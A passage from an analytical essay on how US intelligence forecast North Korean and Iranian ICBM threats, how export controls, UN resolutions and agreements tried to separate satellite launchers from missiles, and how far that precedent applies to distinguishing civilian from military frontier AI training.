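The analysts also expected years of warning. They thought they would probably see signs of engine development two to ten years before a first flight test, and that deployment would normally come at least five years after that. The public warning in 2017 was much shorter. North Korea showed its new engine less than ten months before the engine flew on an ICBM, although it had paraded mock-ups of a different long-range missile since 2012. US agencies may have seen more than they disclosed.

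In GAO's *Foreign Missile Threats* (1996), congressional auditors objected that the agencies had stated their main forecast with "100 percent certainty" despite admitting gaps in their intelligence. That criticism still holds even though the forecast came true, because a single correct result can't show that the analysts were right to be certain.

### The Rumsfeld Commission

Congress also set up a commission of nine outside experts, chaired by the former defence secretary Donald Rumsfeld. In its *Executive Summary of the Report of the Commission* (15 July 1998), the members unanimously concluded that the threat was developing faster than the agencies had reported. They thought that North Korea and Iran could each acquire the means to strike the United States within about five years of deciding to, and Iraq within ten, and that the US government might not know about the decision for several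 of those years.

The commission reached a different answer partly because it estimated how much work remained before a first long-range flight, whereas the agencies had measured how far a program had come from a known starting point. It looked at what a state was putting into the program, including foreign technology, underground construction and the extra cost of secrecy. This method required analysts to extrapolate beyond what the hard evidence clearly supported. The commissioners defended it by pointing out that earlier assessments limited to known facts had lagged behind the real programs by two to eight years. They also noted that North Korea had deployed its medium-range Nodong after what seemed to be one successful test, when the agencies had expected a series.

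The commission wrote that Iran was seeking long-range missile technology abroad, "purportedly" for a satellite launcher, and that this contributed directly to its missile work.

North Korea launched the Taepodong-1 less than seven weeks after the report, and the launch seemed to vindicate the commission. US agencies had not known about the rocket's third stage, which made it a satellite launcher. But the launch was not a complete surprise, because in 1995 some analysts had expected a first flight around 1997 and thought the rocket might be a way to test staging.

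The commission's five-year forecast is hard to test because the five years begin when a country decides to build a missile, and outsiders may not see that decision. If no missile appears, a defender of the forecast can reply that no one had decided to build one. But the commission wrote that North Korea and Iran were "even now pursuing" missiles that could directly threaten US territory. A reader could reasonably conclude that both had already decided, which would put the deadline in 2003. Neither had tested an ICBM by then, and North Korea first tested one 19 years after the forecast.

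In the Arms Control Association's *Rumsfeld Reprise?*, a critic calls the commission's report "spectacularly wrong about its principal premise". That is fair on the timing, but the commission correctly expected new missile states to rely on foreign technology and to test much less than the superpowers had. North Korea's 2017 missiles probably used an engine of Soviet origin, and its first ICBM flew only twice that year before the country moved on to a larger one.

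### From "likely" to "could"

The agencies took account of the commission's recommendations in their next estimate, published in summary as the National Intelligence Council's *Foreign Missile Developments and the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States* (1999). Three changes in the estimate made the threat look closer, even where the evidence about a country was the same.

First, the analysts gave much more attention to what a country could build, while still considering what it was likely to build. Second, they dated a threat from the first flight test rather than deployment. They argued that a state might threaten others with one or two missiles after a single successful test, and acknowledged that this made their dates a few years earlier. Third, their main forecast covered the whole United States, so it counted missiles that could reach only Alaska, while the 1995 forecast had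 covered only the 48 contiguous states and Canada.

The change from "likely" to "could" matters most for satellite launchers, because a launcher says more about ability than about intention. The chance that a missile will exist by some date is

P(missile by the date) = P(decision to build it) × P(success by the date, if the state decides)

Suppose a government has a 20 per cent chance of deciding to build an ICBM and, if it does, a 50 per cent chance of succeeding in time. The chance of a missile is then only 10 per cent. An analyst who writes that the state "could" have one is describing the 50 per cent, but many readers will take it as a forecast. These numbers are illustrative, since no agency has published an estimate of either chance for Iran.

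A "could" forecast makes the government less likely to be surprised by a missile, but it also produces more false alarms. Those false alarms are hard to count because, if Iran never builds the missile, the statement that it could have may still be true. A forecast of what is likely can be visibly wrong, either by predicting a missile that is never built or by failing to predict one that is.

The published summary records that some of the agencies' own analysts thought the prominence given to missiles countries "could" develop lent too much credence to implausible developments. The Carnegie Endowment (1999) objected that the agencies had projected missile programs forward without allowing for major political or economic change. It thought this might exaggerate the threat from developing countries and understate the danger from existing arsenals. The 1999 analysts thought Iraq, for example,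 might test an ICBM by 2015, but the American invasion of 2003 removed the government that would have built it.

Supporters of the new method thought it was more realistic about testing. The Heritage Foundation's *Assessing the Intelligence Community's Report on the Missile Threat* cites April 1999, when Pakistan answered an Indian missile test with two of its own within days. Heritage says Pakistan could do this because its missiles were based on proven Chinese and North Korean designs. This is a good argument about imported missiles, but it is weaker for an ICBM made from an Iranian satellite launcher, because no other country has already tested that missile.

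### What happened by 2015

In the 1999 estimate, most analysts expected North Korea to test the Taepodong-2 that year, probably as a satellite launcher at first, unless it delayed for political reasons. North Korea then suspended its long-range tests, and the rocket did not fly until July 2006, when it exploded. The analysts also thought North Korea was much more likely to weaponize the Taepodong-2 than the Taepodong-1. North Korea is not known to have deployed either as a missile.

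The analysts disagreed about how likely Iran was to test an ICBM. Some thought a test was likely before 2010 and very likely before 2015. Others put the chance at no better than even by 2010 and better than even by 2015. A third group put it at less than even by 2015. Iran tested no ICBM, so the third group's forecast was the closest, but a single outcome is weak evidence that its reasoning was better.

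US officials nevertheless kept using the 2015 date as it approached. In its 2010 report to Congress on Iran's military power, for example, the Pentagon wrote that Iran could probably develop and test an ICBM by 2015 with enough foreign help. Such statements left out the range of opinion in the 1999 summary.

Iran may have lacked the ability as well as the intention. The 1999 analysts expected it to test a satellite launcher by 2010 that it could later convert to carry several hundred kilograms to the United States. Iran flew its Safir launcher by then, but with satellites of less than 50 kg. Army Recognition's *Is the US right to see an intercontinental ballistic missile threat* dates the first flight of the larger Simorgh to April 2016 and gives its theoretical range as a weapon as just over 3,860 km. The 1995 analysts had calculated that Iran would need a range of about 10,000 km to reach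 North America. So the forecast of "could by 2015" probably overstated Iran's ability, even if its leaders had wanted an ICBM.

| Forecast | Result |
|---|---|
| 1995: no new missile able to reach the 48 states by 2010 | Correct |
| 1995: almost no state seeking nuclear weapons able to develop a satellite launcher by 2010 | North Korea tried in 1998; Iran succeeded in 2009 |
| 1998: North Korea and Iran able to strike the United States about five years after a decision | No ICBM test by 2003; dates of any decisions unknown |
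| 1999: North Korea to test the Taepodong-2 that year, barring political delay | Flew in 2006 and exploded |
| 1999: Iran likely to test a launcher convertible to an ICBM by 2010 | Launcher flew, but was far too small |
| 1999: Iranian ICBM test by 2015, with chances from "very likely" to less than even | No test |
| 2025: Iran able to develop an ICBM by 2035 if it decides to | Still open |

### Do satellite launchers "shorten the timeline"?

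More recent US statements often give no date. In 2025 General Anthony Cotton, the head of US Strategic Command, told Congress that Iran's work on satellite launchers would "likely shorten the timeline" to an ICBM because the technologies are similar. This is plausible but nearly impossible to disprove, because it doesn't specify how long the timeline was or whether a launcher would save six months or six years.

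In 1995 the agencies thought that converting a purchased launcher would probably not shorten ICBM development significantly, but in 1999 they wrote that a country could convert one "relatively quickly with little or no warning". The Taepodong-1 was launched between the two assessments, but that launch did not test a re-entry vehicle or a conversion. No state has publicly converted a launcher into an ICBM since then, so it remains unclear which view was right.

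### Sixty Iranian missiles by 2035

In May 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence arm, published a one-page graphic, *Golden Dome for America*. Its text says that Iran could build a "militarily-viable ICBM" from its satellite launchers by 2035, but only if its leaders decide to. The table beneath lists no Iranian ICBMs today and 60 in 2035, without repeating that condition. People often quote the figure as "up to 60", but the table describes it only as an approximate total. On the map, a dashed line marks the Iranian missile as a "potential" capability.

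The Defense Intelligence Agency's *DIA releases 'Golden Dome' missile threat assessment* (2025) describes the graphic as showing threats that an advanced US missile defence would defend against. PISM, a Polish foreign-policy institute, noted that the agency issued it in place of a formal National Intelligence Estimate, which all the intelligence agencies would have prepared together. Unlike in 1999, the public cannot see the reasoning behind the figures or any dissent, though that doesn't make the figures wrong.

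The figure of 60 for Iran is hard to reconcile with the agency's forecast for North Korea. The same table lists ten ICBMs or fewer for North Korea almost eight years after its first test, and 50 in 2035, which implies building four or five a year. At that rate, Iran would need 12 to 15 years to build 60, so it would have had to start by about 2023. Iran has a large missile industry and might build faster, but it would still have to finish developing the missile well before 2035 to have 60 that year.

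News reports sometimes presented the possibility as a plan. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Iran "will field 60 long-range missiles" by 2035, although it had just written "could" and later quoted the condition. The Japan Times listed "Iran 60, up from none today" alongside figures for China and Russia, which already have hundreds of ICBMs. A reader who saw only those numbers would not know that Iran's depended on a decision it might never make. Similarly, in 1998 the Heritage Foundation's *The Rumsfeld Commision Corrects Faulty Assesment* shortened "within about five years of a decision" to "in as little as five years".

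### "Soon", six months or 2035?

The dispute became more urgent in 2026. On 24 February, President Trump told Congress that Iran was working on missiles that would "soon" reach the United States. Four days later, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, in what the US government called Operation Epic Fury.

*Trump's claim on Iranian missile development said unsupported by US intelligence* (The Times of Israel, 2026) cites two people who told Reuters that intelligence officials had not changed the 2035 date. A third source said that even with Chinese or North Korean help, Iran would probably need up to eight years to build an operational ICBM. The sources did not rule out a newer report they had not seen. The day after Trump's speech, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said only that Iran was on a path to "one day" having such weapons.

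In its March *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) repeated the conditional forecast, writing that before the war Iran had developed satellite launchers it could use to build a "military-viable ICBM by 2035 should Tehran decide to do so". ODNI also projected that the number of missiles threatening the United States would grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035, but that total covers several countries and many kinds of missile.

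Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, used slightly different words before the Senate Intelligence Committee on 18 March, saying that Iran had technology it could use to "begin to develop" an ICBM before 2035, if it tried to (*DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*, 2026). Taken literally, this is a much weaker claim, because a program that begins before 2035 might finish long afterwards. She did not explain the difference. The same wording appears in her written statement, which ODNI published as *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), and this suggests it was deliberate.

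At the same hearing, the committee's chairman, Senator Tom Cotton, called Iran's space program "flimsy cover" for half of an ICBM program. He argued that the other half was the re-entry vehicle, which Iran already had on its medium-range missiles. He said some unnamed analysts thought Iran could combine the two and threaten the United States in "as few as 6 months", and asked John Ratcliffe, the CIA director, whether he agreed. The exchange is in SWARK Today's *Chairman Cotton* (2026).

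Ratcliffe replied that Cotton was right to be concerned and that Iran was gaining experience with larger boosters from its "so-called" satellite launchers. He said, "If left unimpeded, yes, Senator, they would have the ability" to reach the continental United States. Ratcliffe gave no timeline, as Roll Call's *Threats hearing leaves unanswered questions on Iran war* (2026) points out, although his "yes" sounds like agreement. Jewish Insider's *Iranian regime is ‘intact but largely degraded’ amid strikes* (2026) also reports that he did not explicitly confirm six months.

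Ratcliffe's answer also assumed the decision to build an ICBM and made the outcome depend on whether someone stops Iran. The written assessment had made it depend on what Iran's leaders decide.

| Statement | Time given | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Intelligence Agency, text, May 2025 | By 2035 | If Tehran decides |
| Defense Intelligence Agency, table, May 2025 | 60 missiles in 2035 | None beside the number |
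| Trump, 24 February 2026 | "Soon" | None |
| Rubio, 25 February 2026 | "One day" | None |
| ODNI, March 2026 | By 2035 | If Tehran decides |
| Gabbard, 18 March 2026 | Could begin before 2035 | If Tehran attempts it |
| Cotton, 18 March 2026 | As few as six months | If Iran combines its launcher with an existing re-entry vehicle |
| Ratcliffe, 18 March 2026 | None | If "left unimpeded" |

Some coverage kept the condition "should Tehran decide." The Washington Examiner's *Missile threat to grow exponentially over the next decade* includes it when quoting the annual assessment's sentence.

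### Is 2035 too early or too late?

Six months looks much too short. An ICBM warhead re-enters much faster than a medium-range one, so Iran could not put its existing re-entry vehicle on a bigger rocket and expect it to survive. David Albright, a former UN nuclear inspector, told Reuters that Iran could launch a very long-range missile because of its space program, but needed "lots of work" on a suitable re-entry vehicle. The 1995 analysts, however, thought a country that could solve the other problems of an ICBM would have little difficulty making a crude re-entry vehicle.

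There are better reasons to think 2035 could be too late an estimate. Iran might get more foreign help than the agencies expect, or hide some of its work. In February 2026 its foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said Iran deliberately kept its missiles' range below 2,000 km. The next month it fired at Diego Garcia, about 3,900 km away. Cotton had earlier listed that island among the bases Iranian missiles threatened, in a television interview reported in SWARK Today's *Cotton* (2026). Iran could evidently fire farther than it had admitted, though still less than half the distance to the American mainland.

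The wording of the estimate also allows for an earlier test. In 1999 the agencies counted a threat as beginning with the first flight test, but the recent documents refer to a "militarily viable" missile, which suggests something closer to a usable weapon. Iran could therefore fly a crude ICBM several years before 2035 without proving the estimate wrong. People who accept the same evidence could give very different dates, depending on whether they are worried about a single missile aimed at one city or a dependable force.

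Critics who think the threat is inflated can point to the earlier deadlines that passed without an Iranian test and the damage to Iran's factories. Israeli strikes in 2024 and 2025 had badly damaged important missile production sites before the 2026 war. Gabbard told the senators that the agencies would update their assessments once they knew the full effect of the new strikes, and that a hostile government, if it survived, would probably need years to rebuild its missile forces. The 2035 date is an estimate of what Iran could have done with its prewar industry.

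## Which rules tried to separate satellite rockets from missiles?

The American forecasts about Iran mostly depended on a decision that Iran's leaders may never make. Governments that did not want to wait for such decisions tried to restrict the rockets themselves. To decide which rockets a rule should cover, negotiators have looked at a rocket's payload and range, the technology inside it, what its owner calls it, and whether its owner announces the launch.

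### Limits on what a rocket can carry

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), which began in 1987, controls large rockets mostly regardless of their purpose. Its members restrict exports of any rocket that can carry 500 kg for 300 km, along with its stages, engines and guidance. The MTCR puts satellite launchers above that limit in Category I with ballistic missiles because it considers their technology "virtually identical".

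Speier (1997), who had worked on the rules for ten years, explained the two numbers in *Prepared Statement by Richard Speier Before the Senate Governmental Affairs Committee Hearing*. A fairly crude nuclear warhead weighs about 500 kg, and 300 km is the distance that matters in the smallest regions where nuclear-armed missiles might be used. To fly that far, a missile needs to reach only about 1.7 km/s, less than a quarter of orbital speed, so nearly every rocket that can launch a useful satellite exceeds the limit.

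American officials had reason to refuse an exception for space. President Reagan's directive *Nuclear Capable Missile Technology Transfer Policy* (1982) warned that a state could develop nuclear-capable missiles through "an ostensibly civil space launch vehicle program". Iraq had tried to buy retired rocket stages from Italy in 1979, India had launched a satellite in 1980, and the German firm OTRAG had flown its rockets in Libya in 1981. An exception for space would have covered most of these cases, since a buyer could simply claim that the rockets were for launching satellites.

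In the memoir *MTCR* (2018), a former State Department official recalls that Richard Perle, a senior Pentagon official, wanted a strict treaty like the one against the spread of nuclear weapons. The other G7 governments refused because developing countries already resented the nuclear treaty as discriminatory. Those governments were more open to an informal group of suppliers. The Europeans also feared extra paperwork for their joint satellite launcher, whose parts crossed several borders before the finished rocket went by sea to South America.

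The seven founding governments published the MTCR's *Guidelines for Transfer* in April 1987. One sentence seems to address the European concern: the rules are "not designed to impede national space programs", as long as those programs "could not contribute" to delivering weapons of mass destruction. That condition removes most of the reassurance, because almost any large launcher could contribute. SIPRI's *NewSpace and the Commercialization of the Space Industry* (2022) also finds no general exception for space programs in the regime.

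Members can export a Category I rocket, but Speier described a "strong presumption" against it that applies whatever the buyer's purpose. A government that approves a sale has to take responsibility for how the buyer uses the rocket. Members cannot export complete production facilities at all. The buyer's purpose can only count against a sale. Members should also deny smaller missiles and components to a buyer who wants them for weapons of mass destruction.

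A dispute over rocket engines for India shows what this approach could achieve and what it cost. Russia had agreed to sell India engines and the technology to make them, and the United States imposed sanctions. In July 1993 Russia agreed to stop the technology transfer and limit the hardware. In return, the United States made Russia a partner in the space station and let it launch satellites with American parts, a concession that Speier valued at hundreds of millions of dollars. The transfers reportedly continued for another six weeks and were 60 to 80 per cent complete by then.

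Those engines burned liquid hydrogen, which makes a very poor missile fuel because it has to stay at about −253 °C. India did not fly its own hydrogen engine successfully until 2014. The rule delayed a satellite launcher by many years while doing little to restrain Indian missiles, which used other propellants. A rule based on hardware, unlike the 500 kg limit, could have treated hydrogen engines more leniently than large solid motors like the one India had already put in the Agni.

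Enforcement was also uneven. Speier told the senators that the United States caught Russia helping Brazil with a satellite launcher in 1995 but waived the sanctions, and that Russia joined the MTCR a few months later. By early 1997, Russian firms were reportedly helping Iran build missiles. The regime has no procedure for expelling a member and no authority over suppliers outside it. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance* describes North Korea, which never joined, as the main source of ballistic missile proliferation.

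Still, the controls seem to have slowed several programs and made them more expensive. Sheldon thinks they have largely kept commercial space technology out of missile programs, though they have had limited success in the Middle East. The states the controls failed to stop were mostly those that could buy from North Korea or replace a refused part themselves.

### Washington relaxes its space export rules

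Until 2025 the United States applied the MTCR to satellite launchers more strictly than the guidelines required. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that the United States barred launcher sales even to fellow members, except for the other founders and India, which received an exception in 2005. A 1993 policy discouraged "new" launcher programs, meaning those the United States had not supported before the regime began.

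President Biden changed this in a memorandum of 3 January 2025. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), officials now consider launcher exports case by case for "select and vetted partner space programs", whether governments or companies run them. The ban on complete production facilities remains, as does the general policy against supporting large military missiles in countries outside the regime.

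Van Diepen, a former senior US nonproliferation official, objects in *Biden Administration Loosens Missile-Related Export Policy* that the looser policy weakens the case against Iranian and North Korean launchers. Western governments had opposed those programs because they considered launchers and missiles interchangeable. If Washington now supplies a launcher program in a country whose missiles it refuses to support, it is treating the two as different. Other suppliers could then send missile technology to their own friends and call it space technology.

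That is a real diplomatic drawback, but the old practice was never very consistent. Washington had long supported European and Japanese launchers while opposing others. The new policy makes explicit that the United States is judging the customer, and it does not change the MTCR's definition of the rocket. Supporters of the new policy see the old practice as the anomaly. In CSIS's *(Still) Awaiting Launch*, Sean Wilson, a former White House space official, argues that the United States had turned a presumption of denial, which it could override when that served its interests, into a flat refusal.

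The change has been slow to reach exporters. In March 2025 a Commerce Department official said the new guidance gave licensing staff more flexibility, as reported in Export Compliance Daily's *US Has Removed ‘Big Barrier’ to Space Launch Vehicle Exports, Official Says* (2025). That September the State Department again loosened its reading of the MTCR, this time for drones, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*. The White House's *The National Space Transportation Policy* (2026), signed by President Trump on 20 August, gave the State and Commerce departments until 18 December 2026 to update space export controls in favour of allies and partners. Wilson wrote after the August announcement that the detailed regulations had so far hardly changed.

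### Bans on missile technology

Export controls apply to sellers. The UN Security Council also tried to restrict what North Korea and Iran did with rockets they had built themselves, and small differences in the wording of its resolutions had large consequences.

| Resolution | Force of the wording | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1718 (North Korea, 2006) | "Shall suspend" | All activities related to its ballistic missile program |
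| 1874 (North Korea, 2009) | "Demands" | Any launch using ballistic missile technology |
| 2087 (North Korea, 2013) | "Demands" | Any further launch using ballistic missile technology |
| 1929 (Iran, 2010) | "Shall not" | Activity related to ballistic missiles capable of delivering nuclear weapons, including launches using ballistic missile technology |
| 2231 (Iran, 2015) | "Called upon" | Activity related to ballistic missiles designed to be capable of delivering nuclear weapons, including launches using such technology |

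Resolution 1718, adopted after North Korea's first nuclear test, left it arguable whether satellite launches were banned. When North Korea launched the Unha-2 in April 2009, the United States and Japan called it a violation, but China and Russia were reluctant to treat a satellite launch as one. The Council settled for a statement from its president condemning the launch. After a second nuclear test that May, resolution 1874 banned any launch that used ballistic missile technology, including satellite launches. Resolution 2087 repeated the ban after the Unha-3 reached orbit.

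This wording made a launch's purpose legally irrelevant. North Korea's launches of February and March 2022 would have been unlawful even if it had proved that they tested satellite cameras. The ban also applies regardless of a rocket's size or military usefulness. It covered both the Hwasong-17 and the liquid-oxygen rocket of May 2024, which would make a poor missile.

The ban did not stop North Korea, which has tried to launch satellites eight times since resolution 1718, including seven times since resolution 1874. It mainly gave other states a legal basis for sanctions without a dispute over intent. New sanctions still require agreement among the permanent members, though, and in May 2022 China and Russia vetoed a set proposed over North Korea's missile tests. In March 2024 Russia also vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored existing sanctions. Russia had voted for the rules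 itself, and it broke them if it helped with North Korea's latest launchers.

Elleman argued in 2013 that the Council was punishing the wrong activity. Elleman thought it reasonable to condemn satellite launches, but wanted governments to save sanctions and embargoes for nuclear tests and long-range missile flights, which matter more to a weapons program. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon three weeks after resolution 2087. No one can know whether a milder response would have prevented that test, which North Korea also had technical reasons to carry out. But a government that expects similar penalties for launching a satellite and testing a missile has less reason to refrain from testing the missile.

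Iran launched satellites in 2011 and 2012 despite a similar ban under resolution 1929. Resolution 2231, which endorsed the 2015 nuclear deal, replaced that ban with weaker language. Iran was "called upon" not to undertake activity related to ballistic missiles "designed to be capable of delivering nuclear weapons." Most governments read "called upon" as a request. The word "designed" mattered just as much, because it made the test depend on what a missile's makers intended rather than on what the missile could do. Iran said it had designed none of its missiles to carry nuclear weapons.

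Governments interpreted the resolution differently when Iran launched a Simorgh rocket in July 2017. The United States, Britain, France and Germany argued that the rocket could carry a nuclear warhead if configured as a missile. They relied partly on the MTCR's limit of 500 kg and 300 km as a measure of nuclear capability. Russia rejected the use of an export-control rule for this purpose. The four governments called the launch "inconsistent" with the resolution but did not call it a violation, and the Council took no action. The resolution's request expired in October 2023.

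### The snapback of 2025

Resolution 2231 included a procedure, known as snapback, for restoring the earlier resolutions if Iran broke the nuclear deal. A party to the deal could report serious non-compliance, and the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Russia and China therefore could not veto the sanctions' return.

On 28 August 2025, Britain, France and Germany started the procedure to restore UN sanctions on Iran. A resolution to keep the sanctions lifted failed in September, as did a Russian and Chinese attempt to delay the deadline by six months. In the European and American view, six resolutions came back into force on 27 September, New York time. These include Resolution 1929, so on that view Iran is again under a binding ban on launches using ballistic missile technology.

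Iran, Russia and China reject this, arguing that the Europeans had already broken the deal by keeping sanctions they had promised to lift, and had skipped its steps for settling disputes. In October 2025 the three governments declared that resolution 2231 had expired on schedule and that its restrictions had ended with it. The Europeans have the better case on procedure, because they followed the 30-day process and neither attempt to stop it won enough votes. But the ban will be hard to enforce, because Russia and China are permanent members of the Security Council and Iran's most likely suppliers, and neither recognises it.

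### Does the Outer Space Treaty protect a satellite launch?

North Korea and Iran have answered these bans by claiming a right to explore space. Article I of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty lets all states use space "without discrimination of any kind". North Korea joined the treaty in March 2009, a month before the Unha-2 launch, and has cited it ever since. Iran signed in 1967 but did not ratify the treaty for decades, so it has relied more on a general right to peaceful space technology.

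The argument fails for North Korea. The same article requires states to use space in accordance with international law, and the UN Charter obliges members to carry out the Security Council's decisions even where another treaty conflicts with them. Resolution 2087 made this explicit by recognising every state's freedom to use space, subject to the Council's restrictions. Iran had a better case while resolution 2231 only "called upon" it to refrain, because that wording was a request and could not override Iran's right to use space. Whether that still holds depends on whether the snapback was valid.

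The treaty supports a complaint about fairness, which is separate from legality. The Council has banned particular countries from launching satellites because of their weapons programs, while South Korea and Japan face no such ban.

### The Leap Day deal

On 29 February 2012 the United States and North Korea announced what became known as the Leap Day deal. North Korea would halt nuclear tests, uranium enrichment at its main nuclear site and "long-range missile launches", and the United States would provide food aid. Sixteen days later, North Korea announced that it would launch a satellite on an Unha-3. The deal had collapsed by the time the rocket failed in April.

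Each side said the other had known its position. American officials said they had warned the North Koreans during the talks that a satellite launch would break the agreement. North Korea's foreign ministry replied that its negotiators had consistently said the agreement did not cover satellite launches. The ministry pointed out that the text referred to missile launches, not launches "using ballistic missile technology".

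The two accounts are compatible, since the Americans could have given a clear warning that the North Koreans refused to accept. Evans Revere, a former US diplomat, later said that North Korean officials had told him in December 2011 that they planned a satellite launch, and that he had warned them of the consequences. The two governments also issued separate statements instead of a joint text. The American negotiators could have used the better wording in resolution 1874, but North Korea would probably have rejected it, so they may have had to choose between an ambiguous deal and no deal.

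Ambiguous wording had not ruined an earlier agreement. In 1999, North Korea declared a moratorium on long-range missile tests, and Washington agreed to lift some economic sanctions in return. Elleman says both sides understood the moratorium to cover the Nodong and anything with a longer range. North Korea launched no long-range missiles or satellites until 2006, so nobody had to settle what the wording meant before then. In 2012, however, North Korea already had a satellite launch planned for April, to mark the hundredth anniversary of Kim Il Sung's birth.

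### Announcing launches

A rule about openness can cover ballistic missiles and satellite launchers without separating them. Under the 2002 Hague Code of Conduct, governments promise to announce launches of both in advance. Each notice gives the general class of rocket, the launch area, the launch period and the planned direction. Members also publish a yearly summary of their programs and may invite observers to their launch sites. More than 140 states have joined, but China, Iran, Israel and North Korea have not.

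Under the code, members should also be careful about helping foreign space programs, because these "may be used to conceal" missile programs. Nobody checks the launch notices, and a member can announce either a missile test or a satellite launch without breaking any limit.

Launch notices are useful mainly for preventing panic. In January 1995 Russian radar operators briefly mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible American missile because Norway's notice, issued weeks earlier, had not reached them. A notice would also have reduced Japan's alarm over the Taepodong-1 launch in 1998, but it would not have shown whether the rocket would help North Korea build a missile. Notices also reveal nothing about hedging, because they cover only launches and a state that hedges keeps its rocket in reserve.

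### Offering launches and punishing space agencies

If a state only wants satellites in orbit, another country can launch them for it. In July 2000 President Putin visited Pyongyang and reported that Kim Jong Il, then North Korea's leader, would give up his long-range rockets if other countries launched North Korean satellites. Kim told South Korean visitors the next month that he had been joking, but American diplomats pursued the idea, and Secretary of State Madeleine Albright discussed it with him in October. Talks the following month ended without agreement on how to verify a deal or what to do about missiles North Korea had already built. President Clinton then left office, and his successor did not continue the talks.

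The offer meets the stated need for launches without giving the customer experience with engines or staging. A refusal would be some evidence that the customer wants missiles, though a government can also refuse for reasons of prestige or secrecy. Access to foreign rockets did not stop Iran from building its own. Russia launched an Iranian satellite in 2005, and Iran put one in orbit itself less than four years later. The bargain of 2000 would be much harder to offer today because North Korea's satellites are openly military.

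The United States also imposed sanctions on the Iran Space Agency and two research centres on 3 September 2019, five days after a rocket exploded on an Iranian launch pad. According to Space War's *US imposes sanctions on Iran space program* (2019), Mike Pompeo said Washington would not let Iran use satellite launches "as cover to advance its ballistic missile programs". He presented the sanctions as a warning to foreign scientists who might work with the agency.

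The new US sanctions may have scared off some foreign partners, but they targeted Iran's civilian space agency, whose liquid-fuelled launchers were less useful for a missile. The IRGC's separate program, built around solid motors, put a satellite in orbit less than eight months later. Other US sanctions already covered the IRGC, so the new ones added pressure on the program that was the smaller missile concern.

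### Limits on range or on numbers?

Iran also imposed a limit on itself in 2017, when its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, told the IRGC to keep its missiles' range to 2,000 km, enough to reach Israel but not most of Europe. Lair, in *Going ballistic*, thinks Khamenei lifted the limit in October 2025, after an IRGC general said that Iranian missiles would reach whatever range they needed. Iran's foreign minister still described the limit as policy in February 2026, a month before Iran fired missiles at Diego Garcia. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Iran Launches Intermediate-Range Missiles toward Diego Garcia, Marking First Combat Use* (2026) treats the strike as the end of the limit.

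Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, argues that range is a poor basis for limits because no missile has a fixed range. Iran could have gained range by putting a much lighter warhead on its Khorramshahr missile, which officially flies 2,000 km with a heavy one, or by using a satellite launcher. Lair's colleagues calculated that a Ghaem-100 launcher with a 1,000 kg warhead in place of its third stage would fly about 4,300 km. Lair leans towards the lighter warhead because it is the simpler conversion. However, Israel described a two-stage missile, which would rule out the Khorramshahr if, as Lair believes, it has only one stage.

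Russia exploited the same weakness in the opposite direction. A 1987 treaty with the United States banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. Russia flew its RS-26 about 5,800 km with a very light payload, so it qualified as an ICBM, which the treaty allowed. It then flew the missile about 2,000 km with a heavier payload. However, as an ICBM, the RS-26 counted toward the limit set by a separate treaty. No other rule backed up Khamenei's pledge, so Iran could drop it without consequence.

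Lair would rather limit the number of missiles, the vehicles and silos that fire them, and factory output. This approach suits satellite launchers well because a space program needs far fewer rockets than a missile force. North Korea has tried to reach orbit nine times since 1998, while the Defense Intelligence Agency expects it to have 50 ICBMs by 2035. The limit would have to cover stored rockets as well as yearly production, because a state allowed to build four a year could launch one annually and have 30 in storage after a decade.

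A limit on the number of missiles would do little to stop a government that wants only one or two to aim at a city, which is the smallest threat. It would also need inspectors in rocket factories, and Lair sees no political will for that on either side of the war with Iran. Lair thinks the range limit was much easier to adopt and still had some value. While it lasted, Iran did not openly test intermediate-range missiles, and when it fired two of them in a war, neither hit the base.

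## How far does the comparison with frontier AI training hold?

The rules for rockets all had to deal with a state that declared a civilian purpose and rivals that doubted it. Frontier AI training, the training of the most capable general-purpose AI models with the most computing power, raises a similar problem. A state, or companies under its laws, may train these models for declared civilian or commercial purposes, and other states have to judge whether the state is really seeking a strategic advantage. In this comparison, the data centre and the trained model correspond to the booster, and military use of the model corresponds to the missile.

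Training happens in data centres, where thousands of specialised chips run for weeks or months to adjust the billions of numbers, or weights, that make up a model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can then run the model. People can use the same model to answer a customer's question, write software or help plan a military operation. Developers can also adapt it to a new task with a little extra training, called fine-tuning.

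### Who has compared the two?

Vaynman and Volpe, whose theory explains why ICBMs and satellite launchers became easier to tell apart after 1970, come closest to making this comparison. Their chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), uses these rockets as a precedent for AI. They argue that the rockets became easy to distinguish because of deliberate choices by the superpowers, not inevitable technical progress. They hope governments and companies will make military and civilian AI easy to distinguish too, for example by running military systems on distinct hardware.

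ICBMs and space launchers diverged because silos made ICBMs better weapons and big liquid-fuelled stages made better launchers. The precedent is less encouraging for AI, because a military gains little by using a different model from the one companies sell, which may well be the best available. It does have good reason to run that model on a separate, classified network, and Vaynman and Volpe think such a network might leave signs that monitors could detect. But classified networks are designed to keep rivals from learning what happens on them. Without deliberate separation of this kind, Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to further blur the line between military and civilian uses, and they warn that a state could use its visible commercial industry to cover up military work.

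A year earlier, Hickey (2024), then at OpenAI, had applied the same theory to AI models in *The GPT Dilemma*. The paper examines in turn what goes into a model, what the model can do, what products developers build on it and how people deploy them. Civilian and military purposes overlap at every stage. Chips that run climate models can also run simulations for military planners, and a model that handles customer support can analyse intelligence reports. Hickey concludes that a state will struggle to show that its intentions are purely civilian, because a civilian model is so easy to convert to military use.

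*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) places frontier computing somewhere between missiles in silos, which are large and easy to watch, and biotechnology, where the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons.

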